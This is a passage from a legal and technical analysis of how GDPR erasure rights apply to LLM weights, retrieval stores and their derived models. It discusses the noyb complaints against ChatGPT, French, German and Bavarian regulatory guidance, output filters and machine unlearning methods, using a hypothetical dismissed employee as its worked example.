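| Current definition, read with *SRB* | Personal data if the developer, or someone who receives the weights, can reasonably extract the fact | Personal data if the employer can reasonably extract the fact |
| Commission, November 2025 | Personal data only if the developer itself can reasonably extract it | As now |
| Council draft, May 2026 | Probably as now, though "actual capabilities" gives the developer an extra argument | Probably as now |
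| Germany and Sweden, June 2026 | Personal data if recipients can extract it, because the developer makes the weights available to them | As now |

The employer's column hardly changes because the employer already knows Anna and can query its own copy. Its position would be less certain with Ben, since every version leaves room to argue that deleting the support record removed the employer's only means of identifying him.

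### Data memorised in a model

Another part of the Omnibus concerns the weights more directly than the definition does. A recital in the Council's May draft accepts that AI models may retain personal data. The draft also contains an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data, such as health information, for data that end up in a training set or a model incidentally, despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The Commission had proposed a broader version of this exception.

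A controller that identifies such data would have to erase them. If erasure is impossible or takes "manifestly disproportionate effort", for example because it would mean re-engineering the model, the controller would instead have to protect the data from being used to produce outputs or disclosed to others. It would also have to check regularly that the protection works and document the results. The Brussels Times reports that the October position retains an exception for AI with added safeguards.

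This is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg authority's claim that LLMs store no personal data, because the model would then contain nothing to erase or protect. The draft also puts the duty to erase first, and treats blocking outputs as something a controller does when it can't erase the data, not as a way of erasing them.

The rule would apply to Ben's illness but not to Anna's dismissal, which isn't sensitive data under the GDPR. The draft creates an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data but doesn't add a similar fallback to Article 17. A developer might argue that if blocking is acceptable for a person's medical history, it must be acceptable for the reason Anna lost her job. That argument has some force as policy, but a developer that relied on it to refuse her request would be asking a court to supply a fallback that the draft doesn't contain.

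## Blocking outputs instead of erasing: the ChatGPT complaints and the French guidance

In 2024 OpenAI refused a man's request to correct or erase the wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for him, but said it could block some answers about him. The campaign group noyb took his complaint to the Austrian data protection authority. The next year it filed a second complaint in Norway, for a man whom ChatGPT had described as a murderer. Neither complaint has led to a decision. In its guidance, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, treats blocking as a fallback for cases where retraining the model would be disproportionate.

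### A wrong date of birth

noyb filed the first complaint on 29 April 2024 for an unnamed public figure. He was Max Schrems, noyb's own founder, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). As noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) tells it, OpenAI said it had no way to correct the date. It could filter answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but apparently only by blocking everything about him. It also failed to tell him what data it held on him or where they came from.

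noyb asked the Austrian authority to investigate how OpenAI keeps personal data accurate, to order it to answer Schrems's access request and bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and to fine it. noyb's summary of these requests doesn't mention changing the model's weights.

Blocking everything about a public figure is excessive for suppressing one wrong date of birth, since people have good reasons to ask about his court cases. A narrower filter can check each finished answer for a date of birth and leave the rest alone.

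The model's weights may not have contained a wrong birthday for OpenAI to erase. In VISCHER's test that summer, GPT-4o seemed to have learned the month and year of Schrems's birth but to be making up the day. Training a new model without any text about Schrems would also have removed the month and year, and the model might then have guessed more wildly. A filter, or a retrieved page with the right date, would have helped him more.

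### The false murder story

On 20 March 2025 noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. (Norway isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR.) Holmen is not a public figure and has never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children. noyb adds that the age gap between the two boys was strikingly close to the real one.

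Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. noyb then asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it would give accurate answers about him, to restrict the processing during the investigation, and to consider a fine. It based these requests on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), which requires reasonable steps to ensure that inaccurate data are "erased or rectified without delay", and did not invoke Article 17. A ruling in Holmen's favour might therefore clarify the law on wrong answers much more than the law on erasing correct ones. Fine-tuning is also an odd remedy for someone who wants data erased, because it changes the weights but may only teach the model to prefer a different answer.

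Between Holmen's question and the complaint, OpenAI released a new model that searches the web. noyb wrote in the complaint that this might make the false story less likely to appear. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement from the same day, noyb said that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* describes failed attempts to reproduce the story with ChatGPT and four other chatbots.

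The answer does seem to have changed, but nobody has shown that web search changed it, and OpenAI had also replaced the model. According to The Decoder, Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat. noyb published only a screenshot of the false answer, so something earlier in the chat may have prompted the story or supplied the correct details. noyb says the story also appeared in other users' accounts, which would make this explanation much less likely, but it hasn't published the evidence. A proper check would involve asking the new model the question many times with search on and off, and asking the old model in fresh chats.

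If search was the reason, it worked like a retrieval store, and the same model without search might still invent a crime. Search may also find very little about a private person. In Wang and Song's experiment, one of the three models sometimes answered from memory when the retrieved text didn't answer the question.

noyb makes two further claims about what remains. One is that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as much as to data it shares. That is right, because storage is processing. The other is that the false information may still be in the model's data, and that only retraining the whole model would make its removal certain. This is more speculative. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen's name with a murder, so there was probably no article from which the model could have learned the story. More likely the model composed it on the spot,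 in which case retraining without any text about Holmen would not stop it from composing another.

noyb's concern makes more sense if the false conversation itself became training data, since ChatGPT by default uses conversations for training. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that. The saved conversation is a much simpler target. It still existed when noyb filed the complaint, and OpenAI can delete it like any other record.

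### What the authorities have done

Both complaints have ended up in Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI's main establishment is in Dublin. noyb tried to avoid this in the Holmen case by complaining only about the American company, OpenAI OpCo. It argued that the Dublin office mainly does sales and doesn't decide how the model works. The argument apparently failed, because noyb's case log lists Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) as lead authority from June 2025. The case was still pending in November 2026.

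The birth-date complaint took a similar route. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024 and decided in September that it was not solely responsible for the case. OpenAI had meanwhile answered the access request, though noyb considered the answer incomplete. The DPC passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's table of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the complaint as pending almost two and a half years after filing.

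Italy's authority found that ChatGPT involved several breaches, including one of the accuracy principle, and fined OpenAI €15 million (Chiara, 2025). The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). *Establish, Then Escape?* explains that the court thought the Italian authority had lost its competence once OpenAI's Irish establishment was recognised. The annulment was therefore based on jurisdiction and doesn't indicate whether ChatGPT's false answers break the law.

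The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has closed another complaint about OpenAI without ruling on it. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns someone who asked for a copy of all their personal data in OpenAI's training text and complained to the Dutch authority in October 2023. OpenAI replied that it has no index of people in that text, and that it could search for a verified identifier such as an email address but wouldn't find every mention of the person that way. It found no trace of this person's email address. It also promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The complainant had earlier said they were dissatisfied, but didn't answer the DPC's last letter, so the DPC treated the complaint as withdrawn.

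An offer like that would do little for Anna. A newspaper article about her dismissal is unlikely to include her email address, so the search would probably miss it. Filtering future training text also would not change existing models.

### The French procedure

The CNIL is more demanding. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (5 January 2026) accepts the EDPB's view that some models contain personal data and adds that LLMs generally do. People can then exercise their rights against the model as well as the training text. A controller should tell the person whether it takes a request to cover the model or the training text, particularly if deleting something from the training text won't change the existing model.

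The developer then has to find out whether the model holds anything about the person. The CNIL doesn't think it is generally possible today to identify everything a model has memorised about someone without that person's help, so it recommends testing. A developer that still has the training text can search it for the person and check whether the model reproduces the passages found. It should also prepare a set of prompts, and it can ask the person for prompts that make the model output the data, such as the opening of the newspaper article in Anna's case. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer should tell the person that the model may have memorised their data.

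These tests affect whether a developer can rely on Article 11, the exception for controllers that can't identify the person in their data. Under that article, a controller also doesn't have to keep or collect extra information just to identify someone. But under Article 12(2), the controller must make it easier for people to use their rights, and can refuse on this ground only if it demonstrates that it can't identify the person.

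Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Models in the dark*, a survey from Karlstad University in Sweden, that developers could use the CNIL's remarks about identification as a loophole by claiming that they can never find anyone in a model. They also doubt that Article 11 lets an authority require such tests, because they read it as prohibiting a controller from processing extra information solely to identify someone. But the article says only that a controller isn't obliged to do so. Their concern for other people's privacy is reasonable for broad extraction attacks, which could reveal data about anybody, but applies much less when a developer runs a prompt that Anna wrote about herself.

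If an output filter already blocks answers about Anna, her prompts will produce refusals, and she will have no evidence that the model holds anything about her. The CNIL's procedure works reliably only if the developer runs the prompts on the model without the filter.

### When cost can justify refusal

Even if the model does hold the data, the CNIL allows the developer to weigh the request against its freedom to conduct a business. This means comparing the sensitivity of the data and the harm their disclosure could cause with the practical difficulty of complying, the cost, including computing and staff, and the environmental impact.

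The French guidance gives two examples. In one, a public figure asks for erasure from an LLM that draws on many public sources and correctly tells users about public figures' roles. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In the other, a model for insurers was trained on real cases, and a man discovers that some questions make it output the financial settlement of his claim. The controller must in principle offer a solution, even though the man never objected to being in the training data.

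Anna falls somewhere between them. Her data came from a public article, and retraining an LLM for her alone would cost millions. But she is a private individual, and the reason for her dismissal could keep her from getting her next job.

The CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy. A developer can handle several requests in one retraining run, but the usual deadline of at most three months still applies. If it can't retrain in time, it can use a filter until the next training run. If retraining is disproportionate, a filter can be the longer-term solution, provided the developer shows that it is effective and that users can't get round it. The CNIL accepts filters as a response to an erasure request even though, in its words, they work "without deleting data from the model itself".

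The CNIL had taken a stricter position in its consultation draft, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024). There it told developers to consider retraining whenever that wasn't disproportionate, and did not offer output filters as an alternative. It also told those who scrape the web to keep the address of every page they use. The final version drops that requirement and adds that a developer who can't identify people needn't keep the training text just to answer their requests. A developer that has deleted its training text can't retrain on a corrected version, so these changes make a filter more likely to be the only practical remedy.

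Grasshoff and colleagues contrast the CNIL's view with that of Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, who argued in 2023 that people can demand full retraining because Article 17 requires erasure and only full retraining is theoretically guaranteed to achieve it. Their argument is weak because it assumes that the law requires such a guarantee. The Austrian authority didn't require one in the insurer's case. If another method left nothing about Anna that anyone could reasonably extract, no personal data about her would remain.

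The CNIL's argument has a gap as well. Cost isn't among the exceptions to the right to erasure in Article 17(3), and Article 17 mentions it only in its second paragraph, on informing other controllers about a request. The CNIL avoids this problem by treating the right to erasure as essentially a result of the right to object, where the controller can rely on overriding legitimate grounds. That works if Anna's claim rests on an objection, but much less well if the developer collected the article unlawfully or no longer needs it, because those grounds for erasure involve no such balancing.

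The dispute is also a little narrower than the survey suggests. Grasshoff and colleagues quote the CNIL's sentence about refusing erasure without mentioning that the example concerned a public figure. And cost is a much better reason for not retraining an existing model than for leaving the article in the next model's training text, since the developer will pay for that training run anyway.

### Telling the model to keep quiet

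An operator that rents its model can't retrain it, but it can add a filter or change what goes into the prompt. *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing the prompt by adding entries to the retrieval store. Each entry covers one thing the model should "forget" and has two parts. One describes the subject, so that the retriever finds the entry when someone asks about it. The other tells the model to treat the subject as confidential. The entry goes into the prompt with the question, and the model declines to answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on models including GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-2-7b-chat, and report that it worked better than three other unlearning methods.

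Wang and colleagues call this "behavioral" unlearning. They say that it hides the knowledge without altering the model's parameters, and they recommend it as a complement to other methods. They also assume that users can reach the model only through the retrieval system. That may be true of Anna's colleagues, but an administrator with access to a downloaded model could bypass the retrieval system.

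Their definition of success is very loose. The model's answer about the target only has to differ substantially from its original answer, while its other answers stay the same. An assistant that wrongly said Anna had left because of theft would meet the first half of that definition. So would one that said the reason for her departure was confidential. A model that had never seen the article wouldn't say that, so a colleague who got this reply would learn that there was something to hide.

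The method also reverses what Anna asked for, because her employer would delete the article and then add a new entry about her to the store. If the entry contained only her name, the retriever might miss it when someone asked who had copied the customer list. For the retriever to find it, the entry would probably have to mention the customer list too, and the store would again contain the fact that the employer had just deleted. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier method because it requires storing sensitive examples, but their own can have the same drawback.

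Ordinary output filters face a milder version of this problem. A blacklist has to include Anna's name, and if the assistant talks freely about every former employee except her, users could infer that she is on the list. The CNIL therefore prefers general rules, such as software that finds names and other personal details in answers and replaces them. It recommends a blacklist only where general rules are not enough, and wants the controller to keep the list secure and check whether the filtered answers reveal who is on it. General rules suit a chatbot that helps people write code, but an office assistant has to mention colleagues by name, so Anna's employer would probably need a blacklist.

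The CNIL's companion text, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), goes further. If measures around a model make it very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data through the system, the *use* of that system may fall outside the GDPR. The provider must prove this with attack tests, and even a malicious user must be unable to reach the model directly. This applies only to the use of the system. If Anna's employer ran a downloaded model behind an excellent filter, her colleagues' questions might fall outside the GDPR, but the model file on the server would still be subject to it. This is consistent with the EDPB's opinion, which considers queries and direct access separately.

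### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning changes the weights themselves. An exact method must produce a model that nobody can distinguish statistically from one trained without the data. In the notation used earlier for the newspaper article, where $U$ is the unlearning procedure,

$$U(\theta_{\text{with}}) \overset{d}{=} \theta_{\text{without}}$$

The symbol means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Retraining from scratch satisfies this by definition. A cheaper exact method, known as SISA, splits the training text into separate parts, or shards, trains a model on each and combines their answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. If $k$ copies of a story are scattered at random over $N$ shards, the expected share of the shards that need retraining is

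$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{k}$$

With 20 shards, removing one article means retraining 5% of the system. If two dozen websites rewrote the story about Anna, the share rises to about 71%, assuming the developer can find every version. Wang and colleagues also say that exact unlearning is feasible in practice only for very small models.

Approximate methods adjust the existing weights to suppress the influence of the data. One method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse to make the original text less probable. This takes far less computation than retraining but does not guarantee that the data are gone. Grasshoff and colleagues report that such methods may leave residual effects, that there is no standard way to verify the result, and that a model's performance can deteriorate sharply as a developer removes more data. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models reproduced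 "forgotten" knowledge when the prompt contained enough related context. In a retrieval system, an old email about Anna in the store could provide that context.

Unlearning can also create a new risk of exposing the removed data. Grasshoff and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers reconstructed removed data with high confidence by comparing a model's outputs before and after the change. Exact methods are vulnerable too. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people who downloaded the old version can keep it, and the update may help them work out what the developer removed.

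| Measure | What changes | State of the weights | How the fact could come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The answers users see | Unchanged | Someone rephrases the question or uses the model without the filter |
| Store entry that demands silence | The prompt | Unchanged | The search misses the entry, or someone queries the model directly |
| Approximate unlearning | Some or all of the weights | Altered, possibly with traces of the data | A different question or related context brings it out |
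| Exact unlearning or full retraining | The model, or the part trained on the data | As if the text had never been there | The developer missed another copy of the text |

### Preventing harm while the data remain

Holmen told noyb he was most scared that someone could read the story and believe it. A filter can prevent that within a day, whereas retraining takes much longer and might not prevent it at all. IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm* argues in general for focusing on what AI systems output rather than on the inner workings of LLMs, as the Hamburg and British authorities propose. The argument is strongest for invented stories. If the model has no stored record of a murder, the only personal data are the false answer and any saved copies, so blocking the answer and deleting the copies covers all of it.

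The case for blocking outputs is weaker when the model has memorised the information. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, said of the Holmen complaint that AI companies can't just "hide" false information while still processing it internally. Her point fits Anna better than Holmen, because the reason for Anna's dismissal is a fact from a real article, and a filter would leave it in the weights. The filter would protect her only while somebody maintained it. A software update could switch it off, and a colleague could ask the same model the same question through another company's app. Grasshoff and colleagues therefore see little role for such measures outside emergencies in which everything else is disproportionate.

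Under the French guidance, a developer that confirmed its model had memorised the article would probably have to block the answer now, remove the article from the training data for its next model, and test that model with Anna's prompts before removing the filter. The developer might refuse to retrain because of the cost, but the CNIL warns that once unlearning methods improve, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

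## Who must erase what: the German guidance on retrieval systems

Anna's request may concern several companies at once. Her former employer runs the retrieval store, a developer trained the base model, and a cloud provider may host the store or the model. The Datenschutzkonferenz's guidance of October 2025 is the closest to an official answer for such systems. It is clear about the store but gives little guidance on the model, and it assumes that one organisation runs everything. Working out how several organisations divide the duties requires other sources, mainly two GDPR rules about passing requests on, the EDPB's opinion on AI models, and guidance from Bavaria and France.

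### The store and the model in the German guidance

In the Datenschutzkonferenz's scenario, one controller operates the whole RAG system on its own premises. The reference documents contain personal data that staff should be able to look up. Ideally, all the facts in an answer come from those documents and the model contributes only the language. The authorities mention that further issues may arise if different companies operate different parts, but they don't discuss these issues.

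The guidance treats the store as an ordinary database. The controller can address each entry directly, so it can find one person's data and delete them from both the vector database and the reference documents. It can also set retention periods after which entries are deleted without a request. The authorities don't mention soft deletion, so an employer that followed the guidance exactly could still leave Anna's note on disk.

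The Datenschutzkonferenz is much less optimistic about the model. Adding a store doesn't reduce the amount of personal data in the model or solve the problems of deleting it. The Datenschutzkonferenz describes people's rights over AI models as largely unsolved and says that this affects RAG systems too. It offers no procedure for operators whose model still produces a fact they have deleted from the store.

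Under the German guidance, a data subject's rights apply to the prompts, outputs, reference documents and vector database whether or not the model is anonymous. This lets the authorities avoid the dispute over whether weights contain personal data, probably deliberately, since the conference that issued the guidance includes Hamburg's authority, which holds that LLMs contain no personal data. The guidance isn't entirely neutral, though, because it also says that controllers usually don't know which personal data their model contains, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view.

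The Datenschutzkonferenz points out that other trained models in the system may raise the same problems as the base model. These are the embedding model and any language model that cuts documents into chunks. The embedding model is probably a smaller worry for Anna, because it outputs numbers and nobody can ask it directly why she left.

The most useful advice is that, before any request arrives, the employer can choose a smaller model, which may have memorised less, since the facts should come from the store. This is reasonable, but in Staufer's tests the memorisation rate for lesser-known people didn't rise steadily with model size, so the employer would need to test the particular model. The authorities also accept that a store may hold sensitive data, such as health information, if the controller meets the legal requirements. They reason that the data don't stay in the model unless someone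 deliberately trains it on them.

### Links that don't show in the answer

When the system passes stored text to the model, the model may connect it with something it learned in training. The Datenschutzkonferenz warns that this could breach purpose limitation, which bars a controller from reusing data in ways incompatible with the purposes for which it collected them. It adds that the connection may not be visible in the output.

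Suppose the employer has deleted the newspaper article, but the store still contains a list of former staff. A manager asks the assistant which of them to invite back for a short project. If the model has memorised that Anna was dismissed for copying a customer list, it might rank her last for that reason but cite her lack of recent experience. Someone who checked the answer for a mention of the dismissal would find none and conclude that the deletion had worked.

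Swapping names would be a better check. The employer could submit the same list many times, sometimes with Anna's name and sometimes with invented ones, and see whether her position changes. It should use several invented names of a similar kind, because the gender or origin a name suggests may also affect the model's ranking.

The authorities present hidden linking as a possibility and cite no experiment that measures it. They tell controllers to look for effective measures when designing the system, but don't name any in that passage. Elsewhere they suggest instructing the model to answer only from the documents. That helps, but Wang and Song found that one model still sometimes answered from memory.

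After an erasure, any remaining entry that names Anna can still prompt the model to use what it learned about her, even if the entry is harmless on its own. The employer should therefore check every entry in the store that mentions her, although she may not have the right to have them all erased.

### What Bavaria adds

The Bavarian commissioner who supervises the state's public bodies has published a short paper on RAG and a much longer guide to AI projects. Neither is addressed to private employers, but both interpret the GDPR, which those employers must also follow.

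BayLfD's short paper *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell* treats embeddings as personal data in most cases if the source text contained personal data, because a similarity search can reveal something about that text. Ameur and colleagues used a similar method when they matched leftover embeddings with planted secrets. On this view, an employer that deletes the text of Anna's note but keeps its embedding hasn't finished the erasure.

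The BayLfD also notes that Word and PDF files usually contain their author's name, whatever the text is about. Anna may have written dozens of reports that are still in the store. Deleting the two documents about her would leave her name in the metadata of those reports, and also in the database if the software copied the metadata along with the chunks.

In the longer guide, *Datenschutz bei KI-Projekten in der bayerischen Verwaltung*, Guttenberg, Kram and colleagues (2026) deal with erasure from the model. They take a stricter line than the French authority and say that an output filter alone does not amount to erasure under Article 17. The controller must delete the data permanently or make them irreversibly unrecognisable (a "deletion equivalent"), so that nobody can process them further without unreasonable effort. If that isn't technically possible yet, the controller may use a substitute,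 but only for a limited time.

According to the same passage, effective access restrictions can satisfy the duty to erase. This is hard to reconcile with the rejection of filters, since filters and access restrictions both leave the data in place. Access restrictions probably can't help with weights because, as the Datenschutzkonferenz explains, a controller can't set which users may see which information inside an LLM. In the store, an employer could block other staff from seeing Anna's note and call it erased, but that looks much more like restriction of processing under Article 18.

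### Which organisation answers for which part

Under the French rule for the store, whoever added the document collection to the system must deal with requests about it, whether that is the supplier or someone else. The CNIL explains that this matters because a person may think a model has learned something about her when the answer came from a connected database or a web search. If Anna wrote to the developer about her manager's note, the developer could truthfully reply that it had never held the note.

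The EDPB says authorities should assess the controller that developed the model separately from the controller that acquired it and now processes the personal data in it. A company that runs downloaded weights can therefore be a controller of the data they contain, even if it had no part in the training.

In an example from Guttenberg and colleagues, a public body buys a fully trained system and runs it on its own servers. The public body has no influence over the training data, so only the organisation responsible for the training, usually the manufacturer or provider, can correct those data. But the public body is responsible for any further use of wrong data that come from the training, and people can exercise their rights against it over that use. The guide advises public bodies to secure the provider's help by contract and to check, before using a system, that they will be able to correct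 and delete data.

The example concerns rectification, but the same division would make sense for erasure. Anna's employer would be responsible for its copy of the weights and for whatever the assistant says about her, while the developer would be responsible for the training text and the original model. The employer couldn't easily carry out its duty alone. It could switch to another model, install a corrected version if the developer releases one, or try unlearning.

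The two organisations can also do different things to find out what the model holds. When a person requests access to their data, Guttenberg and colleagues suggest that the operator prompt the model about that person, but they don't expect the operator to carry out extraction attacks. Under the French guidance, developers are expected to do more, including preparing a set of test prompts. According to the Bavarian guide, it is also unlikely that a person could supply information that locates her in the training data. That seems too pessimistic in Anna's case, since she can send the article.

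If the employer rents access to the model, the hosting company may be its processor for the prompts and answers. A processor must help the controller respond to people's requests, but only for data it processes on the controller's behalf. This duty would cover a log containing Anna's note, but presumably not the model's weights, because the developer trained them for its own purposes.

Two organisations that decide together why and how to process data are joint controllers. Under Article 26(3), Anna could bring her request to either, whatever they had agreed between themselves. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, state that these roles depend on the facts of each case. An employer that only subscribes to a finished model is unlikely to be jointly responsible for how the developer gathered its training text,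 but one that commissioned a model and helped to choose the sources might be.

More detailed French advice on this subject is overdue. The CNIL said it would publish recommendations on responsibilities along the AI supply chain, including for open-source models, in the second half of 2025. In January 2026 it was still promising a sheet on how providers and deployers of non-anonymous models should divide their duties. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists work on how the GDPR applies to such models among the CNIL's plans for 2026. The sheet doesn't appear among the May to early December 2026 items on the CNIL's English-language list of AI publications.

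### Passing the request on

Erasing one copy does limited good if others exist, so the GDPR has two rules about informing other organisations. Under Article 19, a controller that has erased data must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the controller must also tell them who those recipients are. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has to erase data it has made public must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that the person wants any links to the data or copies of it erased.

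Both rules require the controller to pass on information, but neither makes it responsible for what the others do next. They work in only one direction, from the organisation that disclosed the data to those that received them. Anna's employer never gave the newspaper article to the developer, which collected it from the web. So when the employer deletes the article from its store, Article 19 doesn't require it to tell the developer that Anna wants the article out of the model's weights, and she has to make that request herself.

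If the employer rents its model, the system sent the text of the manager's note to another company as part of a prompt each time the retriever found the note. The GDPR defines a recipient as any body to which the controller discloses data, "whether a third party or not", so the definition includes processors. The employer must therefore tell the company that the note has been erased, and should have the company delete any logs that contain the text.

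When the developer erases something, its duties depend on how it distributes the model. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three cases:

1. **The developer offers the model only as a service.** It has to update the model in one place, and customers get the new version the next time they send a prompt.
2. **It gives the weights to known customers.** Article 19 applies, so it must inform each of them if this is possible and proportionate. The CNIL goes further and says that the developer must supply an updated model, if necessary with a contract that allows customers to use only a regularly updated version.
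3. **It publishes the weights for anyone to download.** Article 17(2) applies, and the developer must take reasonable steps to inform others. There is no equivalent rule for rectification.

In the second case, Anna should be able to find out who has the weights. The CNIL's 2024 draft cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (C-154/21) that lets people ask for the identity of the actual recipients, not just broad categories. The developer can answer with categories if it can't identify the recipients, for example because it published something as open source.

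The third case is the hardest. Grasshoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone, noting that people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. They also worry about network traffic, because models take up many gigabytes. Replacing a billion 16-gigabyte files would mean sending 16 exabytes. But there are fewer holders than downloads, since the same organisation may download a model many times. Article 17(2) also requires the developer only to inform other controllers, and a short notice on the download page takes almost no effort. Bandwidth becomes a problem only if the developer also has to send new weights.

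Telling users in a notice that the new version no longer contains the reason for Anna's dismissal would draw attention to what she wanted erased. The developer could instead publish a corrected version, mark the old one as withdrawn and ask users to replace it, without naming anyone. Comparing the two versions might still reveal the change.

Article 19 also has a gap, because it applies to an erasure that the controller has "carried out". A developer that responds to Anna by adding an output filter to its own service hasn't erased anything, so on a literal reading it has nothing to report. Its customers who downloaded the weights would then have neither the filter nor any notice. The French guidance partly fills this gap by requiring the model's provider to make sure that systems using the model have filters, and to give operators the means to apply them.

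### Models that nobody can trace

Informing the people who downloaded a model doesn't reach everyone who holds the data. Other companies fine-tune published models, combine them and release the results, which others may then build on. Grasshoff and colleagues call these derived models "models in the dark" when nobody can properly trace them. If the original model memorised the article about Anna, any model derived from it may have kept it. According to research they cite, companies in these supply chains typically know only the companies directly before and after them.

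Anna therefore can't tell where to send her request. Suppose her employer uses an assistant from a small software company. That company adapted its model from a second company's model, which was adapted from the original developer's. Anna sees only the assistant. If the software company removes the fact from its model, the other two models still contain it. If the original developer removes it, the two later models don't change until someone rebuilds them.

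Sending an update down the chain may not work either, because the more models contribute to a descendant, the less clear it is how a correction to one should carry over. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that a company further down the chain may sometimes be better placed to make the change, for example if the original developer lacks the resources, and they call for standard ways to coordinate this. Their paper is a survey with no experiments, so it doesn't show how often a memorised fact survives several rounds of adaptation. A weakly memorised fact may well fade during those rounds.

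The French authority has built Genmod, which helps with part of the problem by tracing a published model's ancestors and descendants (CNIL, *AI*, August 2026). It uses public information from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and now updates its data every week. If a model has memorised someone's data, a user can look for related models that may have kept the data.

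Genmod can list models for Anna or an authority to test, but it can't show which of them contain the fact. It also can't find a model that a company adapted and never published, so an employer's internal model would be missing from the family tree, even though it might matter most to Anna.

### If the developer trained the model unlawfully

Unlawful processing is one of the grounds for erasure, so Anna's position may be stronger if the developer had no legal basis for using the article. The way the developer collected the text doesn't automatically make the processing unlawful, however. The EDPB's draft on web scraping treats excluding websites that clearly object to scraping as one measure a developer could take to limit the data it collects. If the newspaper had clearly objected to AI crawling, Anna would have a good argument, but probably not a conclusive one.

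The EDPB says that an authority that finds an infringement can order the developer to erase the training data it processed unlawfully. If that isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. It should consider the risk to people, how serious the infringement was, how much personal data it involved, and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. It can also take into account less drastic measures, such as retraining. An order to erase a widely used model because of one article about Anna is therefore very unlikely, though it would be more plausible if the developer had systematically and unlawfully collected data from millions of people.

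The consequences for later uses of the model depend on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB considers three scenarios.

In the first scenario, the developer itself keeps using a model that retains the data. This would cover a developer that runs its own assistant with its own retrieval store. An order to delete unlawfully processed data would normally prevent the developer from using the data later. Without such an order, authorities must decide case by case how far the original infringement affects the later use.

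The second scenario fits Anna's employer if it has downloaded the model, because a different controller is now using it. Authorities should check whether the employer appropriately assessed how the developer had trained the model, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. The level of detail can vary with the risks. For some high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires the provider to declare that the system complies with data protection law, but the EDPB says that this declaration isn't conclusive.

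The EDPB adds that Articles 17(1)(d) and 19 may apply here, for instance by requiring the developer to notify the company using the model. Until it receives such a notice, the employer can say that it made reasonable checks and found nothing wrong. Once notified, it knows that its copy contains data the developer had to erase, and it would probably struggle to justify keeping the old version if a corrected one was available.

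In the third scenario, the developer trains the model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous. If using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use, and the unlawful training doesn't affect it.

The Datenschutzkonferenz (2025) pointed out in the press release for its guidance that adding a retrieval store doesn't make an unlawfully trained model lawful, but added that RAG could be part of the response to such models. It explains in the guidance that RAG can reduce some risks to people and may count as a mitigating measure when a controller weighs its interests against theirs.

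But deleting Anna's documents may weaken that argument. RAG reduces the risk because the model answers from documents that the employer has chosen and can correct. Once the store contains nothing about why she left, the model has no such document to rely on when someone asks. The employer can restore some of the protection by making the assistant say that it found nothing.

Anna may also benefit from voluntary measures that the EDPB suggests for developers. A developer could honour erasure requests even when none of the grounds in Article 17(1) applies. It could also let people report memorised data, with instructions for reproducing the output, and then look for a suitable unlearning method. These measures would help the developer show that its interests outweigh the risks to people whose data is in the training set.

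### Fine-tuning on the stored documents

So far, the manager's note has been only in the store, not in the weights. That changes if the employer fine-tunes a model on its HR files, perhaps to teach it the company's vocabulary. Guttenberg and colleagues point out that every later change to the data requires another round of training.

If a model has been fine-tuned on a note, deleting the note from the store does not remove what the model learned from it. The risk of memorisation may be higher in fine-tuning than in the original training, because fine-tuning comes last and, in the Hubble experiments, biographies that appeared late in training were easier to extract. Even Hamburg's data protection authority associated successful extraction mostly with fine-tuned models.

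It is also much easier to say who is responsible. The employer chose the documents and decided to train on them, so it is the controller of the note in the fine-tuned weights, and it can't refer Anna to the developer. It can't easily plead excessive cost either, because it doesn't need to retrain the whole model. Let $\theta_0$ be the base model, $D$ the documents used for fine-tuning and $d$ the manager's note. The employer can go back to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning without the note:

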